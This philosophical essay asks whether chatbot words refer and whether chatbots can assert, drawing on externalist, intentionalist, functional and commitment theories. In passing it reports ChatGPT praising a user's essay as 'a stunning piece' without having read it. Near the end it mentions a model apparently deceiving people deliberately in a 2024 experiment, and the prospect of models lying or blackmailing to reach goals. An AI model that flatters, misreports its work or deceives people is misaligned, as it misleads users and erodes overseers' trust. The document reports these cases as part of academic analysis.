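Sceptics often argue that a language model receives only form, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in its training text have histories. Uses of "Madrid" lead back through many writers to the city, whether or not the model has any access to that history. This claim is narrower than it may seem. Bender and Koller asked whether a system could *learn* what words mean from form alone, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words refer. The prisoner in the Hungarian library might write a word that refers to bats and never find out that it does. (Not everyone accepts the externalist starting point. Baggio and Murphy have written a rejoinder from the internalist side, which looks for meaning inside speakers' heads.)

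A chain of use gives a word content only when whoever produces the word belongs to the community that uses it. Ants that trace a sentence in the sand don't belong to such a community. The central question for Mandelkern and Linzen is whether a chatbot does, and they don't claim to have settled it. A chatbot converses in ordinary ways, which is some evidence that it belongs. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Such inferences rest on connections between words, which are what language models are best placed to learn.

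Their last thought experiment concerns Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. The case is persuasive against the idea that isolation prevents reference. However, because Izzy wants to get out and means to tell us so, the case is poor evidence that a system without wants or intentions could refer in the same way.

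### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke thought that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor, even though he got it from people who did. Externalists have shown that a speaker can refer to something without knowing what it is or how the word came to refer to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Kripke's point to argue that the speaker may still need an intention.

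Mandelkern and Linzen reply that such an intention can be minimal. Luke intends to speak truly, so in a sense he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness. The name doesn't refer to that person, so intentions with that much content can't fix reference. A more plausible requirement is an intention to refer to whatever the history of the name in one's community makes it refer to. Most speakers don't think about speech communities, so this intention can be at most implicit, like those that Hattiangadi and Schoubye ascribe to small children. Mandelkern and Linzen's account still requires some such intention, and they leave open whether a language model can have it, since someone might argue that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

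Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to eliminate Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to preserve a name's reference when they learn it. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and then asks what purpose the requirement serves. People mostly use familiar names automatically. On Koch's view, the names keep their reference as long as the speaker doesn't decide to use them differently, and a machine without intentions can't decide that. Learning a name is more demanding, because something has to ensure continuity between the learner's use and earlier speakers' use, and repeating the sound isn't enough.

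When people learn a name from others, they preserve its reference by intending to use it as those others did. Koch argues that a language model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build the model to go on using words as the writers of its training text used them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. A system that can't give a name a new use of its own excludes such cases just as well. On this view, "Madrid" on the screen refers to Madrid because training preserves the name's history of use.

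A chatbot can call an aardvark Napoleon if a user says that is its name. Koch can treat this as borrowing too, since the chatbot is continuing the user's practice rather than the historians'. Names that a model makes up are harder for him to explain. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit content without creating any. They defend this view up to a point, arguing that even entirely new text from a model can have a derivative meaning that depends on text written by people.

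But Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had to rename a real historical figure and describe him. The output was about a "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier speaker had used it for him, so GPT-4 couldn't have inherited the reference from earlier uses. As Stone and Stojnić present the argument, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the name can refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to. "Madrid" doesn't raise this problem, but a complete account of chatbot output must also explain new names.

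### An argument from grammar

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch uses a needlessly controversial argument to reach an easy conclusion. Green also points out that the argument doesn't cover every kind of word. "Madrid" and "Spain" may have been introduced by someone naming a place, but nobody introduced "the" or "of" by pointing at something and naming it.

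Green relies instead on Austin's phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Suppose he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, but in a way that is sensitive to the fact that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, so he can say something true without knowing what he is saying. Dust that settles on a countertop in the same shape does not form words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Language models are demonstrably sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meanings. When a model produces "Madrid", the word refers to Madrid because it does so in English. Green accepts that a model's use of a name with two bearers, such as "Aristotle" (the philosopher and the shipping magnate),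 is ambiguous unless the context settles it, and notes that the same is true when people use the name.

Koch's reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, uses Austin's definition against this argument. Austin required a speaker to utter words that belong to a vocabulary, and to utter them "as belonging to" it, which Koch takes to mean with the intention that they belong to it. He borrows an example from Searle in which Italian troops capture an American soldier, who tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German verse that he doesn't understand. On this reading, the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a sentence of German. If that is right, a machine without intentions can't perform phatic acts, and Green's shortcut doesn't avoid the original problem.

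This seems correct as a reading of Austin. Green could still drop the term "phatic act" and keep the claim that sensitivity to grammar distinguishes words from dust. But grammar alone can't give output content. A program could produce grammatical sentences in an invented language whose nouns have never referred to anything, and those sentences wouldn't be about anything either. The chatbot's nouns, by contrast, have been English nouns for centuries, and Koch's account uses this kind of fact.

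Green also attacks Koch's claim that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as people do. Models work with vectors, he says, and they can't see a beach ball and call it red. Koch answers that he was describing what developers build the model to do, not how it does it, and that externalists never required speakers to recognise the things they name. (Many current chatbots can in any case describe a ball in a picture.)

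### What the designers wanted

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that chatbots output true and false sentences, but denies that they belong to any chain of communication. He says training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant was expressing propositions. This comparison understates what training does, because training produces a system that uses the words rather than just a number, and Wheeler himself thinks that system has implicitly internalised a semantics.

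Wheeler proposes that a chatbot's words refer because of what its designers intended. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Wheeler attributes this to a standing intention that the bank and its customers share. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because people designed it to do so. This is derived intentionality, and Wheeler extends it to ChatGPT, whose designers wanted it to answer queries with true sentences. He holds that if an exact duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, its outputs would not be truths, because nobody designed it or trained it on anything people wrote.

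Stone and Stojnić accept this sort of explanation for older systems that turn data into text. In a program that writes weather forecasts, engineers decide which words express which data, so it is clear what they meant "Madrid" to stand for. A chatbot generally has no such data to put into words. When ChatGPT output the phrase "those pieces" in a conversation about a user's essays, no designer had decided that the phrase should refer to those essays, or even that such a phrase would be needed. The bank's message is closer to the weather forecast, because a customer record ties the name "Samuel" to a particular person.

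Wheeler might answer that the designers' general intention is enough. They wanted the system to output true sentences of English, and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is one. But this intention can't give "Madrid" its reference, because wanting English sentences to be true relies on what their words already refer to. The intention can explain why the output should be read as English, which is one of the things Hattiangadi and Schoubye said only the producer's intention could settle.

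Explaining content by the aim of truth also has an awkward consequence for base models, which are not trained with that aim. "Madrid" would refer to nothing in a base model's output, but would begin to refer to a city once fine-tuning had made the answers more accurate. This doesn't follow if content is explained instead by an intention that the system output English, true or not.

### The job of an internal state

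Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for content inside the system. The older *symbol grounding problem* was how a computer's symbols could have any meaning of their own if the computer relates them only to other symbols, and the same problem arises for a language model's vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things that people have called "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, which concerns how an internal state connects to something in the world.

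Some theories of mental representation explain content by *function*, meaning the job that something has because of its history. A heart thumps and pumps blood, but only pumping is its job, because hearts helped earlier animals survive by pumping. On such a theory, a state represents something if its job is to carry information about that thing.

Training could assign jobs in a similar way. Suppose one pattern in a model's vectors leads it to answer "Madrid" when a user asks for the capital of Spain and "Lisbon" for the capital of Portugal. If human raters reward accurate answers, fine-tuning preserves and strengthens this pattern because it matches the facts. The pattern then has the job of tracking which city is which country's capital. The word "Madrid" in the output refers to the city because the state that produces the word refers to the city.

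This explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasize training with human feedback. Predicting text rewards a model for matching what people wrote, even when they were wrong. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that some models can refer to things in limited domains without such feedback. They also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If so, the cameras and booking accounts that seemed to help with bats and train tickets matter less than whether training has given the system's states the right function.

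This proposal promises more than the others because a state with a function of its own would be about Madrid without anyone having to interpret it. A word that refers only through its history or its designers is about something only because of other people's minds, as a map is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* objects that it is unclear what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It can give a sentence the content it needs to be true, even if whatever produced the sentence doesn't understand it.

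The weak point of this account is that the state's job is hard to determine. Raters can reward only what seems accurate to them. This makes no difference for the capital of Spain, but for the history of an obscure village they may reward whatever sounds right, and then the state's job might be to track what raters will accept. Even for Madrid, the training history fits both the job of tracking the city and the job of tracking what reliable texts contain about it, so the reference of "Madrid" is not fully settled. The same difficulty arises for animals. A frog snaps at flies and also at other small dark things that move, and philosophers have long argued over whether the state in its brain represents a fly.

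In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod finds it implausible that language models are sources of mental intentionality, but thinks their words can be meaningful anyway. Words, unlike thoughts, depend on a language that already exists, so he argues against using theories of mental content and instead applies two theories of linguistic content.

Gareth Evans divided the people who use a name into producers, who are acquainted with its bearer, and consumers, who rely on the producers. Grindrod says that on this picture a chatbot can use names meaningfully but can't act as a producer. Ruth Millikan's theory assigns functions to words themselves, so a word's function doesn't have to come from the machine that outputs it. People have kept using the word "Madrid" because it has helped them communicate about Madrid, just as animals have kept having hearts because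 hearts pump blood. But a parrot also repeats words with a long human history, and Grindrod doesn't think it uses them meaningfully, so something about how a chatbot comes to output a word has to distinguish it from the parrot.

### The conventions of English

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence. In their view, output is meaningful as long as it consists of conventional forms with the right causal history and occurs in a conversation that is coherent in the right way, conditions none of which is a mental state.

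Three claims about chatbots can't all be true. It is natural to think that their output is meaningful, many philosophers think that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and there are good reasons to think that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that chatbot output is meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić give up the claim that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, for people as well as machines.

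They defend the first claim partly with their earlier point against ersatz meaning, that critics of chatbots must assume that the output means something. This applies to charges of flattery as well as falsehood. In the exchange about Amanda Guinzburg's writing, ChatGPT also called one of her essays "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Anyone who objects that this is flattery must take the words to express praise. Someone who thinks that users only pretend the output has meaning can reply that the praise is part of the pretence too.

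The positive account starts with the question of which word someone has produced. Its shape or sound doesn't settle this, since people misspell words, and "capital" sounds just like "Capitol". The standard answer is that the speaker's intention settles it. Stone and Stojnić offer slips of the tongue as counterexamples. Psychologists describe speaking as a series of mostly unconscious steps. A concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, along with related entries. The most active entry is selected, and later steps supply the grammar and the sounds. Sometimes the wrong entry is selected, and a speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". She has produced the word "bat" although she didn't intend to. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word she produced depends on which entry was selected, and that this entry counts as the word "bat" because it traces back through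 other speakers to the coining of that word.

A language model has no list of entries, but it has different vectors for the two words spelled "racket", and these affect what comes next. Stone and Stojnić argue that the vectors play the same part as entries. On their account, "Madrid" on the screen is the English name because the model selected it using a pattern it acquired from people's uses of that name, and those uses go back to the naming of the city. The same shape left in the sand by wind and waves would not be the name, because wind and waves don't select anything.

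A word keeps its conventional meaning even if the speaker meant to say something else. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Because "rats" still means rats, her answer is false and she loses the point, even if everyone can see what she meant.

Kripke took the case of a pet aardvark named Napoleon to show that a name keeps its reference only if the speaker intends it to. Stone and Stojnić say instead that the pet's owner has coined a second word that is spelled like the first. That is why nobody can use "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" to talk about both the emperor and the animal. They also do not think that the coiner's intention fixes what a new name refers to. If a friend played the "Marion Starlight" game with Paul Barras in mind, but muddled the facts and described Robespierre, the text would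 be about Robespierre. This judgment is less secure than the one about rats, since one could also say that the friend had told us falsehoods about Barras.

One objection is that conventions bind only those who take part in them, and that taking part requires intentions. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but we count its output as moves because its designers made it conform to them. The comparison is a good one, but it still relies on the designers. Although they don't decide what each move or word means, they are part of the reason the game is chess and the language is English.

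Pronouns were a stronger case for intention, as with the question of who was wearing the red glasses. Stone and Stojnić explain them by rules that govern how sentences connect. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. They argue that the rule is stricter than a guess about what the speaker probably intended. Their evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Without special stress on "her", people hear a mistake about Reagan's sex, even though Thatcher is the only woman around and would make sense as the person Bush worships. Even a speaker who explains that she meant Thatcher seems to have used the wrong pronoun.

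The example supports the claim that intention isn't always enough to determine what a pronoun refers to, but it is weaker evidence that intention is never needed. In the sentence about Phil, the rules determine who "him" refers to only once it is settled how the two halves connect, and the words are compatible with both connections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that only an intention could determine which connection holds. Stone and Stojnić need some feature of the text or of the system to determine it, and where there is none, a chatbot's pronoun may have no definite reference. This problem doesn't arise for "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which contains no pronoun.

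A speaker who says "bat" by a slip of the tongue did not intend that word, but she did intend to speak English and to tell somebody something. Her slip shows that a word can have meaning when the speaker didn't intend to use it, but not that words can have meaning without any intention at all. For that stronger conclusion, Stone and Stojnić rely on the claim that selection and history explain meaning even in the human case, and that intention adds nothing to the explanation. This is plausible for individual words. It is less obvious for the fact that the speaker is using English at all, and there the designers can again supply the intention that the chatbot lacks.

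### Whether the theories need revising

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also take an externalist approach, but they think existing theories are too closely modelled on human speakers. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applications. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the system outputs "550", which means she is a poor credit risk. She asks the bank what makes the number mean that. The bank can show her a diagram with ten layers and about 150,000 weighted connections, but this doesn't answer her question, because different training could have turned the same network into a program that determines people's favourite films. The number's meaning seems to depend on the system's history.

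This is ordinary externalism so far, but Kripke's version involves people who name things and learners who intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. SmartCredit neither named anything nor had such an intention. Cappelen and Dever propose to leave out these human details and keep what is essential, an approach they call "de-anthropocentrized externalism". They suggest choosing among the resulting theories by asking which one would give a system's interpreters the most knowledge.

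Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories apply to language models well enough without changes. Stone and Stojnić also want to remove assumptions about human speakers, but they would remove them from our account of human language itself, so that machines need no separate theory. They object more strongly to the "whole hog" view that Cappelen and Dever defend in a later book (2025). On that view, ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires, and we need new theories of mind and communication to accommodate it. Stone and Stojnić complain that the book doesn't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what we know about how it works.

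Redesigning a theory of meaning to include machines risks assuming that their output has meaning. But treating whatever is typical of human speakers as essential to meaning begs the question against machines. How much revision we need may depend on the system. SmartCredit outputs a number, such as "550", and English doesn't determine what that number measures. A chatbot outputs words that already had meanings, such as "Madrid", so the case for leaving the theories unchanged is much stronger for the chatbot.

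### Content without force

The most convincing account of the chatbot's sentence probably combines three factors. The history and conventions of English give "Madrid" its reference, training passes the word on while preserving its connection to that history, and the designers' purposes help explain why the output counts as English. If this is right, the output is a true statement.

But the same facts give content to sentences that nobody puts forward. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for ten false sentences for a geography quiz, and it outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." History and convention fix the reference of "Barcelona" just as they fixed that of "Madrid". The sentence is false, but the chatbot hasn't asserted a falsehood by supplying what the teacher asked for. Stone and Stojnić also consider a program that finds relevant passages in a collection of text and joins them with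 simple paraphrases. They stipulate that it is mindless but count its output as fully meaningful. It would be strange to say that such a program vouches for anything.

Several of these philosophers separate the question of whether an utterance has meaning from the question of whether its producer asserted anything. Stone and Stojnić warn against confusing the two. Green takes no position on whether machines can perform illocutionary acts. Koch restricts his main argument to what words refer to, as opposed to what a speaker uses them to refer to. Green gives an example of this difference, in which his neighbour points out a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She is referring to the wolfhound, but her word "deerhound" refers to another breed.

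Green argues that sceptics commit a fallacy when they infer that a machine's words have no linguistic meaning because the machine has no communicative intent. Inferring communicative intent from meaningful words is also fallacious, since a chatbot's words can be about Madrid even if the chatbot isn't telling anyone anything about Madrid.

The appeal to function comes closest to explaining how output with content could also be an assertion, because a system whose function is to output truths fulfills it when answering a tourist's question but not when filling a quiz with errors. Some philosophers hold that assertion requires such a function. But a thermostat has the function of displaying the true temperature, and few people think it asserts anything.

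## Whether asserting requires intending, believing and thinking about the hearer

If a thermostat asserts nothing when it displays the right temperature, assertion must require more than true content and a reliable source. Philosophers trying to work out what else it requires have mostly considered human speakers, who nearly always have beliefs, intentions and an audience when they assert something. A chatbot may lack some of these, so it matters which of them assertion requires.

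### Four kinds of theory

Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion into four families, which explain assertion by its causes, its effects, the norms that govern it or the commitments that come with it.

On a causal theory, the guide's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is an assertion because of the mental state that caused her to say it. Frege called an assertion the outward sign of a judgment, and many later philosophers have called it the expression of a belief. Others have turned Grice's account of meaning into a definition of assertion in which the cause must be an intention to change what the hearer believes. If the cause only has to be a belief, a speaker might assert something without intending to communicate, but must still have beliefs.

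Some theories define assertion by its effect on a conversation. In Robert Stalnaker's model, an assertion that the hearers accept adds its content to the *common ground*, which is roughly what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. This doesn't require the speaker to intend anything. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, assuming something for the sake of argument changes the common ground in the same way, so the model doesn't explain what is special about assertion. A speaker can also assert something that nobody accepts. A definition based on effects therefore has to refer either to the effects the speaker intends, which makes intention necessary again, or to the effects assertions are supposed to have, which is an appeal to function.

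Norm theorists hold that to assert is to speak subject to a certain rule, such as "assert only what you know", while commitment theorists hold that it is to take on responsibility for the truth of what one says. Neither theory makes intention necessary by definition, but it may be that a rule can bind only someone who understands it, or that only someone with intentions can take on a responsibility.

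Cappelen and Dever predict that current theories in all these families will prove too specific to humans, and that removing the human details will produce a notion of assertion that machines can satisfy. They don't attempt this themselves. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category, and Dever is sympathetic to the view that ascribing a property to something already commits the speaker to its having that property. If Dever is right, content is harder to separate from assertion than it seems, though he then needs some other account of the unasserted clause in "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the foreign embassies are there." Williams and Bayne think a revised theory is unlikely to succeed. Somebody would have to develop it and then show that it is a better theory of assertion than the existing ones, not merely one that allows machines to assert.

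### Marsili's definition

The most carefully worked-out version of the commitment theory comes from Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, who argues that commitment is necessary but not enough. On his definition, a speaker asserts a proposition *p* by doing three things at once:

1. uttering an expression whose content is *p*;
2. presenting *p* as true;
3. becoming committed to *p*.

The first condition excludes hints. A guide who says "You'll find the embassies in Madrid" may imply that Madrid is the capital, but she hasn't asserted it.

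The second condition answers an objection by the philosopher Peter Pagin. Suppose someone says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." The speaker has accepted responsibility for the proposition but doesn't seem to have claimed that it is true, and could add "and Socrates did exist" without contradiction. Marsili says that to present a proposition as true is to perform an act that succeeds, in the sense of being correct, only if the proposition is true. This makes the phrase "presenting as true" more informative, but it still doesn't exclude guesses.

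Commitment separates assertions from guesses, and Marsili divides it into two parts. Speakers are *accountable* for a proposition if others may criticise them when it turns out to be false. They are *discursively responsible* for it if others may expect them to show that it is true in response to a legitimate challenge, such as "How do you know?"

An asserter has both responsibilities, but a speaker can have either one without the other. In one of Marsili's examples, a man at a dinner maliciously guesses that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he knows the real reasons for their absence. The others may blame him for this, but he can dismiss "How do you know?" by replying that it was only a guess. Someone who agrees to defend an absurd thesis in a debate has to answer challenges to it, but it would be inappropriate to blame her for its being false.

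This definition does not mention belief or intention. In a note, Marsili considers a person who accidentally produces a meaningful sentence in a foreign language. One could exclude this case by requiring speakers to commit themselves knowingly and intentionally, but he leaves the matter open because some philosophers think people can assert things unintentionally.

A chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" meets the first condition if it has content. It arguably meets the second too, since a user who asked for the capital and got "Barcelona" would call the answer wrong. It is harder to say whether it meets the third. A chatbot can often produce evidence when a user asks "Is that true?", and it may withdraw an answer that the user shows to be mistaken. A responsible speaker does the same, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot is accountable to anyone for what it says.

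In deciding whether a chatbot can assert anything, what matters is whether criticizing it would be justified, not whether anyone is able to punish it. Marsili points out that someone who makes a false claim in an anonymous prank call is still open to criticism, even if nobody will ever find out who the caller was.

### The capacity to believe

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams said that he should have put the word "assertion" in heavy scare quotes when writing about a machine. He explained, in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, that our concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

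The words "or does not" matter because people can assert things they don't believe. If they couldn't, nobody could lie. A guide who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain but tells a tourist that it is Barcelona has lied because she has asserted something she doesn't believe. People also assert things they don't believe for honest reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Jennifer Lackey in which Stella, a teacher, firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. When she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, she asserts it without believing it.

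At most, then, an asserter must be *able* to believe or disbelieve what she says. Bernard Williams's remark suggests why this ability matters even though she need not use it. Someone who asserts something either reveals or conceals what she thinks, and a thermostat can do neither because it doesn't think anything.

His remark also requires control over whether one's words match one's beliefs. That seems too strong, because a small child who has beliefs but hasn't yet learned to lie would fail to meet it. Bernard Williams later gave a less demanding account, in which a sincere assertion is the direct expression of a belief. On that account, only an insincere speaker needs an intention about what the hearer will take her to believe, so a creature that always spoke its mind could still assert things.

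A chatbot has something like control over what it states. When asked for the capital of Spain, it may output "Madrid" for a tourist and "Barcelona" for a teacher who wants wrong answers for a quiz. It is less clear whether the chatbot believes that Madrid is the capital. To believe this, it would need an internal state that works like that belief and that the quiz answer contradicts. If it has no such state, it only produces different sentences for different requests. Experimenters have looked for such states.

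G. E. Moore noticed a puzzle that also links assertion to belief. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, yet it is an odd thing to assert. A common explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. Suppose a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and then, when the user asks, outputs "I am a computer program and have no beliefs." I doubt many users would find this absurd. Perhaps they never took the first sentence as a sign of belief, in which case they weren't treating it as an ordinary assertion. Or they may have ignored the second sentence as a stock disclaimer.

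### The intention to speak

A simple argument against the view that chatbots can assert things is that speech acts are acts, to act is to do something intentionally, and chatbots have no intentions, so they perform no speech acts.

van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, hold that ChatGPT can't assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and can't take responsibility for its text. Their main concern is whether it can be an author. They imagine a student, Alice, whose teacher gives her paper an A+ and says that she learned something from it. It then turns out that ChatGPT produced the paper. The text is as good as before, but it is hard to see whom the teacher should now praise for it, or whom she could ask why a certain passage is there.

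Van Woudenberg and colleagues describe what they call normal writing. A normal writer knows that she is writing and what she is writing about, and the words are her own. She usually also addresses readers and wants to affect them in some way, but van Woudenberg and colleagues don't consider this essential, since people also make notes for themselves or type for practice. So their account requires a writer to have intentions but, unlike Grice's account of meaning, doesn't require those intentions to concern anyone else's mind.

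They also mention people who write under hypnosis. If one of these people wrote "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most of us would probably say she hadn't claimed anything, even though she understands English and believes the sentence. This is good evidence that intention matters for assertion.

According to Williams and Bayne, Reto Gubelmann also argues that chatbots can't assert anything because they lack intentions, and he emphasises that language models have no interests of their own. Engineers do choose what a model is for, whereas even a simple organism works to keep itself alive. But someone can intend to do a thing for another person's purposes. A guide who recites facts about Madrid only because her employer tells her to still intends to tell the tourists those facts. To exclude chatbots on this ground, one has to show that they have no aims at all, including aims they get from somebody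 else.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues think that when ChatGPT's sentences are true, their truth is an unintended by-product of predicting the next word. That may be a fair description of a base model, but it is less fair of one that developers have fine-tuned to give correct answers. And a system that produces text one word at a time might still follow a plan, as people do when they speak.

It is also unclear how much an asserter has to intend. A traveller who means to tick "goods to declare" on a customs form but ticks "nothing to declare" has made a false declaration he didn't intend. But he did intend to fill in the form, so his mistake, like a slip of the tongue, doesn't show that something with no intentions at all could assert anything. Commitment theorists who think it could will need a different kind of example.

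### Tiehen's argument from causal understanding

One can also deny that chatbots assert things without denying that they have intentions. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that they can't have intentions *about other minds*. ("LLMs" are large language models, and a *theory of mind* is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and so to predict and explain what people do.) He grants that "It is raining" keeps its conventional meaning when a chatbot outputs it. His argument has three premises:

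1. Language models can't understand causal relations.
2. Understanding minds requires a causal theory of them.
3. Speech acts require intentions about the hearer's mental states.

The first two premises imply that language models don't understand minds and have no concept of belief. All three premises together imply that language models can't perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from the Spanish city of Murcia between 1600 and 1836. Rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month, so P(rain | prayer) > P(rain). The economists who studied the records think drought explains both, because in that region a long dry spell tends to lead to rain and also leads people to pray. If they are right, getting the church to pray would not change the chance of rain,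 so P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain), where "do" means that somebody intervenes to make the prayer happen. The correlation would be the same if the prayers had caused the rain. Pearl concludes that nobody can work out causes from correlations without some causal assumptions. He thinks standard language models have only correlations to learn from and no such assumptions.

The argument's weak point is the claim that these systems have only correlations. Their training text also contains reports of experiments, and statements about what causes rain. Tiehen could reply that a system with no prior grasp of causation would learn only which words tend to occur near "cause". But whether anyone can learn meaning from text is an old dispute, and Pearl's point about correlations doesn't settle it. Fine-tuning also differs from passive observation, because the model produces answers and the feedback depends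 on them. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl, and he mostly assumes Pearl's view to see what follows from it.

The second premise is a version of what psychologists call the Theory-Theory. It holds that people understand one another by relying, usually without noticing, on a theory with clauses such as "Fear causes flight behaviour". On such a theory, pain might be the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes anxiety. Someone could learn what pain is from this description only if they already understood "causes". The main rival is simulation theory, according to which people understand others by using their own minds as a model. Tiehen sets it aside without arguing against it. Simulation may not help chatbots much, since a system with no beliefs or pains of its own would have nothing to use as a model.

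For the third premise, Tiehen uses an analysis close to Grice's, in which an asserter intends the hearer to form a belief by recognising that intention. He is willing to replace "intention" with the less demanding "objective", as the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have proposed, because having an objective about someone's beliefs also requires a concept of belief.

This premise is the easiest to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions speakers who repeat an assertion with no hope of convincing anyone. A suspect who says "I was in Madrid" for the tenth time is still asserting it, even if he knows the detective will never believe him. John Searle avoided this problem by requiring only that speakers intend to be understood, which still involves thinking about the hearer. But if Marsili is right, a speaker can assert something by committing to it, without such intentions.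 Tiehen accepts that his argument may fail on other theories of assertion. If asserting is expressing a belief, for example, a speaker might be able to assert something without having the concept of belief.

Tiehen also discusses an imaginary church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. Whenever someone mentions a drought, the chatbot outputs "Please God, make it rain." Tiehen denies that the chatbot is praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand its words and respond. I find this convincing about prayer, but prayer may be a special case. We expect a person who prays, unlike one who mentions the capital of Spain, to want something and to hope that someone is listening.

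The most obvious objection to Tiehen is that language models do well on tests of theory of mind. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look for it in the basket. Harder questions involve nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about other beliefs. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions with six levels of nesting, while human adults answered 82% correctly.

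Tiehen replies that a model can pass these tests without inferring hidden mental states. Children can't see beliefs, but the text a model learns from contains words such as "believes", and the model can learn which words go with them. He adds that a system that really understood minds would use this ability all the time, for example to plead, bargain or threaten in pursuit of its goals. He finds little evidence that language models do this.

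This last point could easily go out of date. Tiehen's examples are from 2023 and 2024, and he says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence of a theory of mind than any test score. He concedes that a 2024 experiment, in which a model appeared to deceive people deliberately, is relevant. If later models regularly lie or blackmail in pursuit of a goal, then by his own standard he should reconsider.

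### Whether people meet these demands

A requirement for assertion is suspect if ordinary speakers don't meet it. Williams and Bayne note that children under three arguably can't yet think about other people's mental states in the way Grice's clauses require. But a toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today seems to be telling him something.

The classical accounts may require too much even of adults in ordinary conversation, as Williams and Bayne note, citing the philosophers Evan Westra and Jennifer Nagel, among others. The evidence suggests that people sometimes reason carefully about what a listener thinks, but more often use cruder mindreading or rules of thumb that don't involve thinking about mental states. For example, a guide who hears the same question forty times a day can answer "Madrid" without thinking about what the tourist believes.

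Some versions of the requirement may be impossible for anyone to meet. If a speaker's intention includes the intention that the hearer recognise that same intention, then stating it in full produces an endless series of intentions. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that no human could grasp such a series.

Grice's defenders can repeat his point that speakers rarely spell out such intentions to themselves. If someone asked the guide why she said "Madrid", she would answer that the tourist wanted to know. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case against machines. If being ready to give such explanations is enough, a chatbot may qualify, because it can produce them too. If it isn't enough, we need to know what else the busy guide has. Plausibly, she wants the tourist to understand her even when she isn't thinking about it, and the toddler wants to be understood too. The objection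 about children and busy adults therefore shows that we can't exclude chatbots just because they have no elaborate thoughts about their hearers, but it doesn't show that chatbots assert things.

### Speech whose job is to inform

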